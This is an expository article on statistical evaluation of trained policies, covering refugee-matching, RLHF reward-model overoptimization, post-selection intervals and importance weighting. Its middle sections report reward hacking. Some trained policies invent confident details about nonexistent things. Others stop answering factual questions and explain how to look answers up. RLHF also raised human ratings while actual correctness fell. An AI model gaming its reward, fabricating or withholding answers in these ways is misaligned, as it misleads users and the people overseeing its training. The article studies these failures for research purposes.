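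In one simulation study, researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 others, and did this for 250 sets of refugees. The estimated gains were around 60% with gradient-boosted trees, the method used in the study that the simulation was modeled on. They were smaller with penalized logistic regression and random forests, although under other simulation settings these two methods were more biased than the boosted trees. Evaluating the assignments with models refitted to resampled data removed most of the random forests' bias, but it left the boosted trees' bias large and didn't reduce the regression's.

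The simulation shows that the method can report a large gain when there is none, but it doesn't show that the published gains were false. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated the original assignments with methods that remain valid when the prediction model is wrong. Employment in the data was 33.7%, and the model-based estimate of the gain was 13.2 points. Inverse probability weighting, which uses only the outcomes of refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them, gave an estimate of 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 28.8. A version that also uses the model's predictions gave 9.6 points, with an interval from −4.5 to 23.6.

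Bansak and colleagues found similar gains in other versions of the analysis, most of them statistically significant, and no evidence of a winner's curse. They suggest that their models may have underestimated how much the best location varies from person to person. The two intervals above include both a gain of zero and the full original estimate.

The bias formula carries over to reward models, with responses in place of treatments. The conclusion about splitting does too, since a second reward model trained on a separate half of the comparisons can share the first one's systematic errors. The 60% figure doesn't carry over, because it depends on the simulated refugees and locations. The remedy is easier for language models, because a developer can run the new policy on any prompt and ask people to rate the response, whereas nobody can observe how a refugee would have done in another city.

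### Measurements of proxy and gold scores

Collecting human ratings throughout a training run is expensive, so researchers often use a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the comparisons that train a smaller proxy model and later scores the optimized policy.

Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022, with a gold model of 6 billion parameters and proxies of 3 million to 3 billion. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score was close to

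$$d(\alpha-\beta d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning.}$$

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose its form using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then confirmed it up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

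Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much additional comparisons help. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and the best of up to 8,192 responses. The highest gold score that a proxy could reach grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

Their theory treats the qualities of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and they contain no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than the best of those $2pM$, which limits its average gain to

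$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the policy's divergence from the original. The limit from $K$ has the same form as the information bound for reused data. With $p=1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit from $M$ by only 37%. A plain logarithm fits the measurements of the smallest proxies almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

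Wang, Du and colleagues found in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) that the gold score levelled off but did not fall much. They trained small Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps against a Qwen or a Llama reward model, and used two larger reward models for the gold score. They also asked the policies neutral factual questions and questions about things that don't exist. The second column of the table gives the share of the proxy gain that the gold score didn't match, and the other columns compare behaviour before and after training.

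| Policy and reward model | Proxy gain without gold gain | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, Qwen reward model | 41% | 10% → 10% | 83% → 97% |
| Llama policy, Qwen reward model | 61% | 21% → 10% | 95% → 100% |
| Qwen policy, Llama reward model | 43% | 10% → 67% | 83% → 17% |
| Llama policy, Llama reward model | 66% | 21% → 98% | 95% → 30% |

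Both reward models predicted held-out choices with 80% accuracy, but their errors changed the policies in opposite directions. The Qwen model scored confident details higher than honest uncertainty. Policies trained on the Llama model's scores learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving it. The models' accuracy on the original policy's responses did not indicate either outcome.

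Independent normal errors would remove the same share of the gain throughout training. But in one of the Qwen runs, the unmatched share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. For best-of-64 sampling, training reward models on more comparisons reduced the unmatched share, from 42% with 5,000 pairs to 17% with 80,000.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI-safety experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert, and the policy's own base model acted as the reward model. The expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps. For stories, this training achieved at most 8% of the gain from training directly on the expert's scores, and for experiment plans it achieved at most 39%. Retraining the reward model on the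 expert's written assessments of the latest responses recovered the full gain, with a third as many expert assessments for stories and a tenth as many for plans.

### Guarantees for the proxy score and for human ratings

All the guarantees of post-selection inference can hold for the proxy score:

- A holdout of fresh prompts gives conditional coverage, whatever the training algorithm did.
- Bonferroni intervals give simultaneous coverage for a fixed list of checkpoints (saved versions of the policy), and PAC-Bayes bounds can cover everything that training might produce, though often too loosely to be useful.
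- If the developer reports several checkpoints, false coverage rate control limits the share of intervals that miss their proxy scores.
- If the developer picks the top-scoring checkpoint from a fixed list, the runner-up's score gives a conditional interval.

But when the reward model overrates the final policy by half a point, as in the example, all these intervals are centred about half a point too high.

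Human ratings of the final policy estimate a different quantity, which is how often people prefer its responses to the original policy's. Suppose the developer stops training and asks people to compare the two policies' responses on 400 fresh prompts, without telling them which is which. If they prefer the new policy 60% of the time, the 95% interval is 60% ± 4.8 points. The ratings are independent of everything that produced the policy, including the reward model's errors, so the interval has conditional coverage, as with data splitting. The developer does not have to widen it to account for the number of training updates.

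The other guarantees become useful when people rate several checkpoints. With 400 comparisons for each of ten checkpoints, simultaneous intervals are ± 6.9 points at the same preference rate. If the developer always reports the best five, intervals that control the false coverage rate are ± 5.5 points. If the developer reports only the top-rated checkpoint, a conditional or hybrid interval applies. The correction only needs to account for the choice among these ten finished policies, regardless of how many others the training run could have produced.

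Human raters must evaluate the policy that the developer will use. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports a human evaluation in which two raters preferred the trained policy in 70.0% and 71.5% of 200 comparisons. The comparisons came from checkpoints throughout training, so these averages can hide a decline at the end.

Ratings that influence training can no longer serve as a holdout. Wang and colleagues tested random audits, which replaced the proxy score with the gold score for some responses and fined those that the proxy had overrated. They kept the expected fine constant. Because the audits made the gold score part of the training objective, they used separate language models as judges. The judges preferred the trained policy to the original in 71% of comparisons when 20% of responses were audited with a small fine, and in 67% when 2% were audited with a large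 fine or none were audited.

Using scores to decide when to stop training is also a form of selection. In Ye and Benton's baseline, the expert scored the policy every 50 to 100 steps, and training stopped when the score fell. The winner's curse can inflate the best checkpoint's score, so the developer should report a final set of ratings collected after choosing the checkpoint.

### Estimating a new policy's value from old ratings

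Fresh ratings cost money, and for a treatment policy they would mean trying it on real people. Importance weighting uses old data instead. Given $n$ responses from the original policy with human ratings $Y_i$, the estimate is

$$\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,Y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i\mid x_i)} .$$

If the new policy $\pi$ gives a response five times as often as the old policy did, that response's rating counts five times. The estimate is unbiased if the ratings played no part in choosing $\pi$ and the old policy could have given every response that $\pi$ gives. This weighting method is called inverse probability weighting when it is used to evaluate treatment policies.

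The variance grows as the new policy moves away from the old one. As a rule of thumb, $n$ old ratings are worth as many new ones as $n$ divided by the average squared weight. In the example where the share of overrated responses rises from 1% to 50%, those responses have a weight of 50 and the others about 0.5, so the average squared weight is about 25. A thousand old ratings are then worth about 40 new ones. With only 100 old ratings, there is a 37% chance that none is of an overrated response, which would leave no evidence about the responses that make up half of the new policy's output.

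For best-of-$n$ sampling, the average squared weight is $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about $n/2$, so when $n$ is 256, a thousand old ratings are about as informative as eight new ones. Reinforcement learning can lose much more information, because the weight of a response is a product over all its tokens (word fragments). If each token multiplies the average squared weight by 1.01, a thousand tokens multiply it by about 21,000.

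The same problem explains the wide intervals for refugees. If the 43 locations were equally large, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would have gone where the algorithm would send them. With 34% employment, the interval would be ±19 percentage points. Bastani and colleagues call this the "medium data" problem, in which there are enough data to fit a convincing model but too few to check the policy without it.

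A reward model can make the estimate more precise without biasing it. The augmented estimator starts from the proxy score and corrects it by the reward model's observed errors:

$$\tilde J(\pi)+\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,\big[Y_i-\hat r(x_i,y_i)\big].$$

If the reward model was trained on other data, this estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, though a bad model makes the interval wider. The method also works with fresh ratings, where every weight is 1. In the example, suppose people accurately rate the new policy's responses to 400 prompts, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The ratings alone give an interval of ± 0.10. Using them to correct the average proxy score from 10,000 other prompts narrows the interval to ± 0.05 and keeps the estimate unbiased.

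Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model with the weights, so that old comparisons count as if they came from the current policy. This produced better policies in their summarization and chatbot tests. However, the weight of a comparison is the product of its two responses' weights, which can reach 2,500 in the example. Their bound on the reward model's excess loss grows in proportion to the largest weight. Raising the weights to a power below one reduces the variance but brings back some bias.

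In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) account for the variance when choosing the policy. For each treatment policy, they calculate the expected improvement over the old policy and the expected z-score, which is the estimated improvement divided by its standard error. They then find the policies for which neither can increase without the other falling. The decision-maker picks one, which is then tested on held-out outcomes using inverse probability weighting. Prediction errors can lead to a worse policy but don't bias the test.

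A new policy gets a higher z-score by changing treatment most where the expected benefit is large relative to the noise. Mixing the new policy with the old one doesn't raise the z-score, because it shrinks the improvement and its standard error by the same factor. Suppose the old policy treats half of all patients at random, and treatment raises the outcome by 2 points in one group and by 0.2 points in another of equal size and equal noise. Treating everyone gives the largest expected improvement. Treating the whole first group but only 55% of the second keeps 92% of that improvement and, if the noise is large relative to the effects, raises the z-score by 29%.

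The policy with the highest z-score is therefore often random for some people and close to the old policy. In extreme cases, the z-score of the policy with the largest expected improvement can fall towards zero as the number of people grows.

### When the ratings are wrong

Human ratings may also differ from true value. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF raised human evaluators' ratings of performance by 9.4 points while actual correctness fell by 1.8 points. A valid interval for the ratings would have shown an improvement even though correctness had not improved.

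People can also be unsure of their own preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants did not notice in 91% of these trials, and some gave reasons for preferring the rejected response. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content received ratings across the entire scale, and suggested repeating items to find the ones people rate inconsistently.

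Wu also trained reward models on comparisons in which half the labels had been flipped at random, which leaves no information about preferences. Using these models to choose the best of up to 64 responses brought no improvement, as measured by a model trained on the original labels. The scores they gave the chosen responses still rose with the number of responses, because the expected maximum of a set of scores increases with the size of the set.

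Random inconsistency between raters only widens an interval, but an error that most raters share, such as trusting a confident tone, shifts it. The shift grows as training makes responses that trigger the error more common. Experiments with a gold reward model can't measure this shift, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, because such experiments treat the gold model's judgements as the truth.
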